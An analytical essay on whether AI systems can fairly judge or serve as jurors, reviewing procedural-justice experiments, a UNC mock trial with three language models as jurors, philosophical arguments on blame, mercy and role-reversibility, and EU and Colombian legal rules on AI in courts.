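A driver who appeals a machine's decision to a judge may want a second opinion, but she may also want someone to listen to her. Since the 1970s, psychologists who study procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches decisions, have found that people accept losing more readily if they had a chance to speak and felt that the court treated them with respect.

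*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) draws on this research to give two explanations for why people value a chance to speak. Speaking may change the result, and it shows that the court regards the speaker as a member of the community. In some studies, people found a procedure fairer when they could speak, even though their words had little influence. But they must feel that somebody is listening, so a sham hearing doesn't help. People also want specific and sincere reasons for the decision, especially when they lose.

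### John Smith loses his case

To test whether a machine could make people feel fairly heard, Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020, matching the population by age, gender, race and politics. Each read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In the second, the police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he waved a gun during a bank robbery, the teller died of a heart attack, and he asks for a light sentence for manslaughter. John loses in all three, and for the manslaughter he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

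The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, and described both as highly competent. They also varied whether John had a hearing. In the algorithm's version of the hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Finally, some participants read that anyone could follow the decision through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted, while others read that the reasoning was too complex to describe simply.

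Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they gave the algorithm 0.47 points less than the human. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did an understandable decision. The average ratings for each story, worked out from the published regression results, were:

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
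| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 |

The gap looks wider for the prison sentence than for the camera refund, but the difference could be due to chance. The type of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Participants thought it fairer for an algorithm to send John to prison for fifteen years than for a human to refuse him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which is how John's camera dispute was decided. Participants may also have thought an armed robber deserved his sentence, in which case their ratings partly measured whether they liked the result.

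### A hearing before a machine

In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. This time participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points less fair than a human. A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30, together about the size of the gap. Participants rated an algorithm that heard John and gave an understandable decision no less fair than a human who did neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

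The comparison favors the machine, because a human who offered the same hearing and clarity still scored higher. But courts often face this uneven choice. Many people now get a decision based on documents alone, and a court that can't afford to give them all a hearing before a judge might be able to give them one before a machine.

Chen and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a hearing helps less when a machine conducts it. In the bail experiment, a hearing added 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm. In the earlier experiment, it added 0.47 and 0.13. Either difference could be due to chance, but the hearing added less for the algorithm both times, so a hearing before a machine may well be worth less to people. About a fifth of the participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, which probably makes its effect look smaller than it was.

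The researchers then asked why people preferred the human. They estimated that only 2% of the gap came from a belief that John had less of a voice before the algorithm, and 12% from a belief that the algorithm understood his perspective less well. Doubts about its thoroughness accounted for 27%, and doubts about its accuracy for 29%. If this is right, people object to machine judges largely because they expect them to be less thorough or accurate, and better machines could address that objection.

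These percentages are less certain than the other results because they depend on an assumption that, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can verify. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy and voice, so some may have disliked the algorithm first and rated its accuracy lower as a result. They doubted its accuracy even though the story described it as very accurate, so a court that publishes a low error rate for its software may not convince everyone.

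Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when few participants had ever talked to software that could answer them sensibly. Participants were also judging what happened to someone else, John. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* describes an experiment that asked 608 Americans to imagine their own divorce, but the case was still hypothetical. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, reviewed the British evidence for the Nuffield Foundation and counted 45 AI tools in use or in development in the justice system. She found no British study of how people fared when AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide their own cases. So there is hardly any evidence about the people whose reactions matter most, those who have just lost a real case decided by a machine.

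### Who objects, and to what

Most of the more recent surveys and experiments find that people prefer human judges, but their results differ on how much this preference depends on the task. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that the consistency of language models makes people more willing to accept them for technical work but less willing to accept them for decisions that require value judgments. They report that 79% of lawyers use such tools, for example in legal research, while 96% of respondents to a professional survey thought that having AI represent clients in court "goes too far". They also report that 70% of the public favor AI in a supporting role, but only 2% have high trust in it for key decisions.

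The general pattern is plausible, but the evidence is untidy. Zhang and Xu took their figures from many separate surveys, so they compare what some lawyers do with what other people approve of. They also cite 35% as the level of trust in AI for judicial decisions, though their own table labels it as trust in the judicial system. Low trust in the existing system would, if anything, be a reason to try something new.

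Their pattern seems to conflict with the results for John's camera and his prison sentence, where the task made no detectable difference to the gap. Both findings can be true because legal research differs from judging much more than one kind of judging differs from another. *Algorithms in the court* describes a similar split in the wider research on automated decisions. In some studies people see algorithms as less fair because algorithms lack intuition, while in others people's views of fairness depend on what the algorithm is doing.

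In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) showed 1,800 Americans descriptions of judges setting bail or passing sentence. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than those who used AI. But Black participants found the AI-assisted decisions fairer and more trustworthy than white and Hispanic participants did. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Kim and Peng found in 2024 that Americans were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did.

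Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. Somebody who expects a biased judge has less to lose from a machine. This suggests that people's ratings of machine judges partly reflect their view of the human judges they would otherwise get. People in a country with corrupt judges might therefore welcome machines that those with good judges would reject. But the machines may not be fairer, since a program trained on biased decisions may repeat the bias.

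Differences between countries are much less certain. Zhang and Xu describe China as welcoming consistency, the United States as suspicious of it and Britain as somewhere in between. They infer this largely from what courts and professions have done. Nobody seems to have tested John Smith's story on matched samples in all three countries, and Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold outside the United States.

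### An identical ruling with a different author

In all these experiments, participants might have thought that a machine would decide the case differently. Joseph Avery, a lawyer and psychologist at the University of Miami, removed that possibility by showing every participant the same ruling. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes a vignette in which a court interprets a law about the use of a public park. Some participants read that the judges had worked alone, others that AI had helped with the research, and others that AI had researched and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved.

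In Avery's *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025), participants gave an AI-drafted ruling less moral authority. They also thought it less able to change people's moral beliefs and a poorer guide to what society accepts. These effects were smaller, but still present, when AI had done only the research. Avery found the same pattern for statutes and concluded that the more a court uses AI, the less people respond to its ruling as law.

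This is a serious difficulty for Shenzhen's courts and for any other court where software drafts decisions and a judge signs them. Sargeant likewise reports that even limited AI assistance in tribunals may make the public see the process as less fair and less dignified. But experiments that tell people about the AI can't show how they react when nobody mentions it. Avery acknowledges that courts have adopted a good deal of AI without a measurable fall in public trust, but responds that it is still early and that the public doesn't see much of this use. If so, the easiest way for a court to protect its authority would be to keep quiet about its software, which would be the wrong lesson to draw.

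Avery calls problems such as bias and secrecy "easy", because people can at least imagine how to solve them. His "hard" problem is whether a machine's ruling could ever be law in the full sense, even if it reasoned perfectly. He offers the experiments as evidence that the hard problem is real. They show that people care who wrote a ruling, but no survey can settle whether people are right to care.

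### Why distrust is a weak reason

The claims that people don't trust machine judges and that people are entitled to a human hearing often appear together, but the first doesn't prove the second. Suppose that researchers in 1950 had surveyed the public and found that people rated women judges half a point less fair than men. Some losing parties might have been less willing to obey a woman. That would still have been a poor reason to keep women off the bench, because the fault lay with the public's opinion.

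Distrust of machines may be better founded than that prejudice was, but then the argument depends on the reasons for the distrust, such as errors or a supplier nobody can question. The distrust could fade as people use accurate systems, or grow after another scandal like Robodebt. In the meantime it has practical consequences. A county court judgment achieves little if losers ignore it, and Chen and colleagues point out that a court could lose the money it saves by using machines if fewer people comply. Lopes (2025) thinks that machines damage perceived fairness in ways human judges do not, even when both are biased. That would be a reason for a court to adopt machines slowly, but it would not show that deciding cases by machine wrongs the people involved.

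People can also be satisfied when they shouldn't be. Chen and colleagues worry that a court could hold long hearings that never affect the machine's decision and give soothing but untrue explanations. A litigant treated this way might go home feeling that the court had listened to him, and a satisfaction survey would not detect that he had been cheated.

The argument from being heard is based on what a court owes people, regardless of how they feel. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, says that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". A doctoral researcher at the University of Galway, in an article republished by Stuff, writes that generative AI cannot recognise suffering, remorse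 or vulnerability as a human can. On this view, a person is entitled to be heard by someone who can understand what the case means to her, even if she would never notice the difference.

### Four minutes with a judge or three hours with a machine

Suppose a landlord asks a court to evict a tenant who is four months behind on her rent. The judge has sixty of these cases to hear in a four-hour morning, or four minutes for each. The judge asks whether the tenant owes the money. The tenant says yes, and the judge orders her to leave within a month.

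In another town, a machine hears a tenant in the same position and listens for three hours. It asks why she fell behind, and learns that the council stopped her housing benefit by mistake and that her daughter has school exams in May. It reads the council's letters and lets her stay until June, which the law in this example allows.

The second tenant took part in the way Fuller described, and her evidence affected the outcome, so it is hard to say what she has lost. The first tenant had a human judge but almost no chance to present anything.

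People value attention partly because it is scarce, so a judge's attention may show respect in a way that a machine's does not. A judge who listens gives up time that could have gone to something else, while a machine could listen to every tenant in the country at once. But the tenant came to court to keep her home, and four minutes of attention shows her little respect, though most of the fault lies with whoever gave the judge sixty cases.

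Understanding is the stronger point. The judge has a home and knows what it is to be afraid of losing something. Avery sets out the case that a machine has no such standpoint, using the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a sealed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man handles words without understanding them, and a machine could discuss the tenant's fear in the same way. This is disputed. Avery notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett treated human consciousness as a kind of illusion, which would make the machine's lack of it less important. Avery also allows that a machine might be conscious without anybody realising.

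If understanding matters because it leads to better decisions, researchers can test whether the machine's decisions are worse. If it matters for its own sake, the judge in this example still provided very little of it. She could have understood what the exams meant to the family, but she never heard about them. A tenant choosing between only these two courts would be sensible to pick the machine.

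That choice doesn't refute the argument from being heard. If the argument is right, the tenant was entitled to enough time with somebody who could understand her, and neither court gave her that. A fairer test would give the judge three hours too, and have her ask the same questions and make the same order as the machine. Suppose the tenant saw her judge only on a screen, and learned a week later that it had been software. Would she have any complaint other than that the court had deceived her?

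People's reactions to other messages suggest that whether they mind a machine making a court's decision depends on what the court is deciding. Most people would be hurt to discover that a chatbot wrote a friend's letter of condolence, even if every word was apt, but wouldn't mind that a computer wrote their tax bill. Adding up arrears is similar to calculating a tax bill. But when a court decides whether a girl's exams should outweigh a landlord's right to his property, or tells a man that he deserves fifteen years in prison, the person affected may reasonably want the decision to come from someone to whom such things matter. This is a reason of principle for using human judges, and it is much stronger for some tasks than for others. However, the Americans who read about John Smith did not clearly make this distinction, since they marked the algorithm down by a similar amount for the camera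 and for the prison sentence.

A court could also use the machine to give the judge more time for each hearing. If it helped landlords and tenants agree on a repayment plan in forty of the sixty cases, the judge would have twelve minutes for each of the other twenty. It could also take down each tenant's story beforehand, so that the hearing could begin with the exams instead of the arrears. Tenants should be able to correct these accounts, so that the judge hears their version rather than the machine's.

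Somebody would still have to decide which cases go to the judge. The Galway researcher warns of a two-tier system in which some people get a human judge and others a machine, and points out that calling a case simple is a human decision. Courts are already unequal, since two companies fighting over millions can have weeks of a judge's time while a tenant gets minutes. But I agree with the warning about simple cases, because the tenant's case looked simple until somebody asked why she owed the rent. It would be safer to let her ask for the judge herself.

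## AI jurors in a mock criminal trial: conviction, punishment and mercy

Unlike an eviction court, a criminal court declares that a person did wrong and may imprison them for it. In October 2025, the University of North Carolina (UNC) law school staged a mock trial in which three language models decided whether to convict.

### The trial of Henry Justus

Joseph Kennedy, a law professor at UNC, based the trial on a juvenile case he had once defended. He set it in 2036, under an invented AI Criminal Justice Act, and presided as judge. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script. A system built by one of the university's librarians turned their words into text and fed it to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

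UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the trial of Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old at a school where one student in ten was Black. Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old, testified that another Black student had demanded his money while Henry stood behind him with a "menacing" stare. When the prosecutor asked whether he would have handed over the money if Henry had not been there, Victor said no, because he would have had a fighting chance of running away. According to the prosecutor, Henry was nearly twice Victor's size, and had come off the wall, boxed him in and smiled. Henry testified that he never moved towards Victor and knew nothing about a robbery.

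Standing near a robbery is not a crime, so to convict Henry, the jurors had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he shared the other student's intent, or that he had helped or encouraged the other student. Henry's lawyer argued that fear can lead honest people to make mistakes, and that Victor may have jumped to conclusions when he saw three Black students together.

Cade reports in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* that the models deliberated in front of the audience for nearly 13 minutes. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first because Victor had identified Henry immediately and consistently. Claude argued that Henry's presence and an ambiguous reaction did not prove a shared intent. Grok said it was "torn". After several rounds, ChatGPT changed its position, and all three voted not guilty. In the real case, a judge quickly convicted the defendant, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals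 upheld the conviction.

One staged trial shows very little about accuracy. Nobody can check the verdict against the truth, and the students' testimony was not the testimony the real judge heard. ChatGPT may have changed its position because the others had the better argument, or only because they disagreed with it. The observers' objections about what the trial lacked are more useful, because they suggest what people expect of a criminal verdict besides a correct assessment of the evidence.

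Some objections were technical. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, said nobody knows whether a program that predicts the next word has any picture of the world that it could be more or less certain of. He also noticed that models had reported confidence of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If that figure is a probability of guilt, it falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the verdict should be not guilty. Others pointed out that the models had read a transcript and could not see the witnesses. The student prosecutor told Cade that she still caught herself watching her tone of voice and body language.

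Eric Muller, a UNC law professor in the audience, expected the industry to respond to each complaint with an upgrade. In posts quoted in Landymore's *Law School Tests Trial With Jury Made Up of ChatGPT*, he imagined companies giving the bots a video feed to read body language and "backstories" to replace experience. He called this the "instinct to repair" and warned that it could bring technology into the jury box. A video feed would address the complaint about body language, but not Kennedy's objection. According to UNC School of Law, Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because people who may lose their freedom want and need other people to judge them.

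### Judges who could be defendants

The best-known argument comes from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They accept that the usual reason for keeping humans involved, that people catch errors machines miss, will weaken as machines improve. They argue instead for "role-reversibility", the principle that people who make decisions in a democracy should be liable to be affected by such decisions themselves, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. A juror who convicts Henry of robbery lives under the same robbery law, and could one day be the defendant while someone like Henry sits on the jury. She therefore judges him knowing that she could have been the defendant, and the verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves.

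Jury trials are their main example, though they don't claim that anyone invented the jury for this reason. They also say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that a machine cannot experience punishment as a human does. This is an objection in principle, since even a model that made no errors would not be liable to go to prison.

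One objection is that human judges hardly ever face the risks of the people they sentence. A well-paid judge in her fifties is very unlikely to stand trial for a school robbery, and no court could try her as a juvenile because she is an adult. Henderson (2025), one of the two authors, largely agrees about the present system, calling American criminal justice "woefully non-role-reversible" in *In Defense of Pardons*.

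Defenders can answer that role-reversibility concerns a person's legal position, not her statistical risk. The law of robbery applies to the judge too, however unlikely she is to be charged under it. This answer saves the argument but weakens it, because the feeling that "it might have been me" depends on the judge being able to imagine herself as the defendant. Ordinary jurors probably do this better than judges. Eisha Jain, another law professor on the UNC panel, said real jurors talk about their own lives, including how they made decisions at 15. A juror who was once a large, awkward teenager might know that boys smile when they are nervous.

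But jurors imagine themselves more easily in some people's places than in others'. In a 2012 study of criminal trials in Florida, Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson found that juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. This serious bias seems to have depended on who was in the pool, so role-reversibility is a better argument for mixed juries than for human judges in general.

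Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), who imagined the syntax monster, replies differently in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might reach without it. One such end is preventing people who are exempt from a law from applying it cruelly. With human judges, the way to do this is to make them subject to the law too. A machine has no friends to protect or crimes of its own to excuse, so the danger may not arise in the same form.

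The ministers who set the machine's instructions and the company that trained it would have to stand trial before it like everyone else, but they are well placed to arrange an exception for themselves. If citizens could prevent that, a court without human judges would keep much of what role-reversibility protects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would say that something was still lost, because equality between judge and judged is valuable in itself and not only for the abuses it prevents.

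### Someone to answer for the verdict

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas uses the rule of law to examine the relation between judge and judged. He thinks the debate about AI judges has focused too much on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglected the process. He names three process values: explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

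The assumption of repair supplies only the first of these, since a repaired machine reports truthfully how it decided. If Henry's mother asks why the court has taken her son, the machine can give her a true and complete explanation. But it cannot take responsibility for the decision as its own act, regret it, or owe her an apology if it proves wrong, so someone else would have to apologise on its behalf. Reciprocity requires more than an answer, because judge and defendant must each recognise the other as a person who can give reasons and be moved by them, and whose life can go badly.

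These two values support different human institutions. Jurors are ordinary citizens, so they rank high on reciprocity, but they are among the least answerable people in a courtroom. They usually give no reasons, and no appeal court can ask them for any. A professional judge must explain her decisions and can be overruled, but she may have little in common with the people she sentences. The real judge in Henry's case was answerable, and the appeal court confirmed the judge's decision. Anyone who defends human courts on both grounds has to admit that neither jurors nor judges fully provide both.

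Tasioulas does not think the process values settle the question by themselves, and this seems right. How much they matter must depend on the decision. A driver who owes £85 needs an explanation and a way to correct mistakes, but would probably not miss reciprocity. Someone facing ten years in prison has a much stronger claim to reciprocity.

### Who can blame Henry

A conviction differs from other unwelcome decisions because it condemns the person convicted. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, whereas a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, need not. Someone fined for theft may lose the same amount of money as someone who loses a civil case, but is also condemned as a thief.

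If a guilty verdict is an act of blame, it matters who delivers it. People can blame one another for breaking shared rules because they hold themselves to those rules too. A smoke alarm can detect a cigarette in a hotel room but can't blame the smoker. On this argument, a language model can report that the evidence meets the legal test for robbery, even more reliably than any juror, but it can't condemn Henry because it isn't a member of his community.

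The best reply is that communities assign blame through institutions. Elected legislators have already declared robbery wrong and set a punishment for it. Once the court has established that Henry took part, the condemnation may come from the law, regardless of who or what established that. Most convictions also involve no jury. Kennedy pointed out that most American defendants take a plea bargain, in which they admit guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence, so the realistic alternative to an AI trial is often no trial.

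A plea bargain at least includes the defendant's own admission, and a judge has to accept it. The reply also works better for some verdicts than for others. Whether Henry knew about the robbery is a question of fact, but whether the man outside the pub used reasonable force depends partly on how people ought to behave when threatened, which the legislature has deliberately left to the jury. Software could imitate even that kind of judgment. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, ran about 10,000 simulated decisions and found that leading models reproduced patterns in how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, including patterns that contradict the legal textbooks. The models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much each one matters.

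Arbel suggests that judges use such a tool as they use a dictionary, to check their intuitions rather than to make the final decision. This fits well with the argument from blame. A prediction that most citizens would blame the man outside the pub is useful evidence of the community's standards, but those citizens haven't heard his case or blamed him.

The argument from blame requires humans to decide whether to convict and to make the judgments of reasonableness and responsibility behind that decision, but it doesn't require them to do the detective work. People blame a burglar based on a DNA match they could not check themselves. Jurors could likewise accept a machine's finding that Henry had joined in the robbery and still be the ones to condemn him, as long as they were free to reject the finding.

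### The burden of doubt

In the film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, an AI judge tries a police officer for killing his wife. The officer has 90 minutes to bring his "guilt score" down from 97.5% to 92%, or the court will execute him. Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries at Wesleyan University, used the film to argue that a score is no substitute for the way jurors deal with doubt.

She writes that a machine accounts for how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must attend to what kind it is. Suppose two jurors both think Henry is 80% likely to be guilty. One is unsure because of a gap in the prosecution's case: the prosecutor never called a third student who saw everything. The other has heard every witness and still cannot tell whether a smile meant encouragement, which may be more than anyone can know about another person's mind.

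A good model could probably draw this distinction. It could list the missing witness as a reason for doubt, much as the machine in the eviction example generated a question about why the rent was late. The stronger part of Chakravarti's argument is about how doubt affects the juror. She knows that she may be about to hurt an innocent person, and Chakravarti thinks the gravity of this is an essential part of judging. By convicting, the jury shows that it is willing to be accountable for the punishment. A model that convicts with a confidence of 0.97 has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

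She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared judging others because judgment belonged to God. Whitman suggests that a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people could share the responsibility. This history can also be used against the argument, because if the rules about doubt and unanimity developed partly to ease jurors' consciences, they made each juror's burden lighter. An innocent prisoner bears nearly all the weight of a wrongful conviction, since modern jurors go home after the verdict and nobody punishes them for an honest mistake.

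Her distress may still be useful to him. Someone afraid of convicting an innocent boy will probably reread the transcript, and jurors who come to regret a verdict sometimes support the prisoner's appeal. But if the burden matters because it makes people careful, researchers can test whether anxious humans make fewer mistakes than untroubled machines, and they could find that the machines make fewer. The burden is a reason of principle only if it matters even when it changes nothing. That view has some merit, because a society that imprisons people without anyone being troubled by it has made punishment very easy and may come to punish more. But this argument is about the people who punish, and Henry could fairly ask why he should run a greater risk of prison for the sake of their moral seriousness.

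### Mercy and the jury that refuses

Mercy means punishing someone less than he deserves, so it begins only once everyone accepts that the punishment is deserved. A court that excuses the driver whose son had an asthma attack is applying equity, not mercy, because she doesn't deserve the charge. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that sparing a blameless defendant is not an act of grace, because he owes nothing that anyone could forgive. The three models that acquitted Henry found the case against him unproved, so they weren't showing mercy either.

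In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. They tie this to their earlier argument, since a judge who could be in the defendant's place is more inclined to be merciful. The claim is milder in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February. It says that legal rules can't fully explain mercy and that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

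Mercy is difficult to program. A machine could let off one burglar in ten at random, but that would be a lottery. It could instead shorten the sentence of every burglar who shows remorse, but then a remorseful burglar who got no reduction could appeal. Once a rule determines who receives leniency, those people are entitled to it, so granting it is no longer an act of mercy.

A human judge faces much the same problem. If she spares one remorseful burglar and not another, she must either give the second a reason, which starts to look like a rule, or admit that she has none. So the argument may show that mercy fits badly into any legal system that promises to treat like cases alike. Defenders of mercy can reply that forgiving one person does not create a duty to forgive everyone, just as a lender may cancel one friend's debt and not another's. But the lender is giving away her own money, while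 a judge who forgives is using a public power.

Some writers understand mercy differently. *Mercy in Context* takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum the idea that a merciful judge reads a defendant's life as one reads a novel, with attention to past and present hardship. Mercy in this sense overlaps with equity, and it is much less clear that a machine could not show it. A language model can read a defendant's whole history in seconds and pick out what an overworked judge would miss. But if Henderson and Brennan-Marquez are right, a model has no standing to demand a punishment, so it cannot give one up.

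In jury nullification, jurors acquit a defendant even though the evidence proves that he broke the law, because they think the law is unjust or the prosecution is wrong. Jain told the UNC panel that this checks the government's power. She doubted that the AI jurors could have come up with this or questioned why a scuffle over money at school was a criminal case at all. In experiments by Katz and Zamir, models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, which supports her doubt about the models of 2025.

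A developer could tell a model that it may refuse to convict. But the state or its supplier would have written that instruction, and could delete it before prosecuting the government's critics. Human jurors are a check on the government because it can't reprogram them. This institutional argument for keeping human jurors is stronger than the claim that a machine could never think of refusing.

According to Mike Fox of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, American courts remove potential jurors who express sympathy for acquitting on grounds of conscience, tell the rest that they are judges of the facts, and hide the likely sentence from them. A human jury chosen and instructed this way may be no more likely than ChatGPT to question whether Henry should be on trial.

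Jurors can use their power to refuse to convict out of conscience or out of hatred. Some northern juries before the Civil War would not convict people who had helped slaves to escape. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old, and the men soon described the killing to a magazine for money. Because a court does not ask jurors for their reasons, it cannot tell which motive led them to ignore the law.

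A legal system could allow mercy outside the trial. Henderson defends the pardon, by which an elected official can reduce or cancel any sentence. Voters can at least see who receives pardons and object. If a machine convicted Henry, a governor could still release him. But a pardon usually comes after months or years in prison, if it comes at all, and a governor has far less time to consider Henry's case than a jury does.

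### Counting the innocent

An innocent defendant may not care about the arguments for human verdicts. If an AI is less likely to convict him by mistake, he has an excellent reason to prefer it. The open question is how many wrongful convictions by humans would outweigh those arguments.

Suppose that 10,000 people stand trial and 2,000 of them are innocent, and that human jurors wrongly convict 5% of the innocent. That makes 100 wrongful convictions. All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because courts learn of a wrongful conviction only when somebody manages to prove it. The cost of keeping human jurors depends on how much better the machine is:

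| Innocent people the machine convicts | Extra wrongful convictions with humans | Human verdicts for each extra one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 125 |
| 4% | 20 | 500 |
| 4.9% | 2 | 5,000 |

An innocent man who faces three years in prison if convicted can do a similar calculation. In the first row, a human jury adds four percentage points to his risk of conviction, or an average of 44 days in prison. In the last row, it adds about one day. Many people might accept an extra day for a jury that could understand them, blame them or let them go, but few who know they are innocent would accept six weeks.

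No formula gives the point at which the argument fails, but the first row looks indefensible. Everyone on trial receives a human verdict, but 80 people go to prison so that the rest can have one, and those 80 could not be expected to accept any of the arguments for human verdicts. In the last row, the arguments still have force. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that their reason would remain even if machines were better in every practical respect, but it could still be outweighed.

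Letting each defendant choose between an AI and a human jury would not work well. Innocent people would tend to pick the more accurate court and guilty people the one more likely to err or forgive, so asking for a human jury would begin to look like an admission of guilt. If a conviction expresses the community's blame, people other than the defendant also have an interest in who delivers it.

A court could require both the jury and the machine to convict, an option the sum also leaves out. The human jury would decide first, without seeing the machine's opinion. An acquittal would be final, and a conviction would stand only if the machine agreed. If the machine convicts 1% of the innocent when working alone, at most 20 of the 2,000 would go to prison, and only one would if its mistakes were unrelated to the jury's. Jurors would still do the blaming and could still refuse to convict, although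 they might feel the burden less if they knew that a machine would check them.

This protection also means that fewer guilty people are convicted. If jury and machine each convict 85% of the 8,000 guilty defendants, and their mistakes are again unrelated, the two together convict about 72%, and 1,020 more guilty people go free. Much of the harm would fall on their victims, including Victor if he was right about what Henry did.

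## What laws and courts have reserved for human judges

Legislatures and courts have already had to write rules for AI, although philosophers still disagree about blame and mercy. Most of these rules reserve the final decision for a person. They differ in how much of the earlier work they also reserve, and in whether the reasons given for them would still apply if the software improved.

### The European Union's AI Act

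The AI Act (European Union, 2024) sorts AI systems by risk. It classifies as high-risk any system that assists a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. Companies may still supply these systems if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July.

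Article 14 also requires human oversight. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The article does not require a judge to check every result, so it would do little to help a judge who has 1,000 drafts to sign in a week.

The clearest statement about judges in the European Union's AI Act is in its preamble. Under *Recital 61* (2024), AI may support judges but not replace them, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves. No article of the Act repeats this sentence, and Article 5, which lists the banned uses of AI, does not mention AI judges. A government that used software to decide parking claims would therefore go against the Act's stated purpose, but it could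 argue that it was not breaking any particular article.

Recital 61 justifies treating court software as high-risk by citing bias, errors and opacity, which are largely technical problems. It gives no separate reason for keeping the final decision human, so we can't tell whether the legislators would still have required a person if the software had none of these problems.

The Act exempts most administrative work from its high-risk rules. Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The European Commission gives the example of a court tool that prepares a case and proposes text for the final decision, based on the outcomes of similar cases. The preparatory part might be exempt if a court used it on its own, but the two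 parts together are high-risk. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting an AI judge into modules that seem harmless separately.

### The right to refuse an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An order to pay a parking charge, for example, has a legal effect. Aziz Huq found the Article 22 right very hard to justify.

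Article 22 of the GDPR allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't list these rights for the third case, although a recital recommends human intervention there too. A parliament could therefore automate parking claims by statute, and the GDPR would mainly affect which safeguards the statute had to include. A separate directive covers police and criminal courts, and it requires the authorising law to at least let the person obtain human intervention.

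EU law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid this rule by paying somebody to click "approve". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a court decision drafted by AI might still count as automated if a judge signs it without reading it.

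### ChatGPT in a Colombian judgment

A Colombian mother sued her autistic son's health insurer, which was charging him for treatment and refusing to pay for his travel to therapy. The family lived in extreme poverty. The judge who heard the appeal asked ChatGPT about the rights of autistic children, then copied the questions and answers into the judgment.

The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024 in ruling T-323. According to the court's bulletin on the ruling, *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024), the court did not question the judgment's validity, because the judge had decided the case and worked out the reasoning before consulting ChatGPT. But it found that the judge had not been open or careful enough about using the tool. The court also ordered the insurer to pay for more of the boy's journeys than before and to stop charging him.

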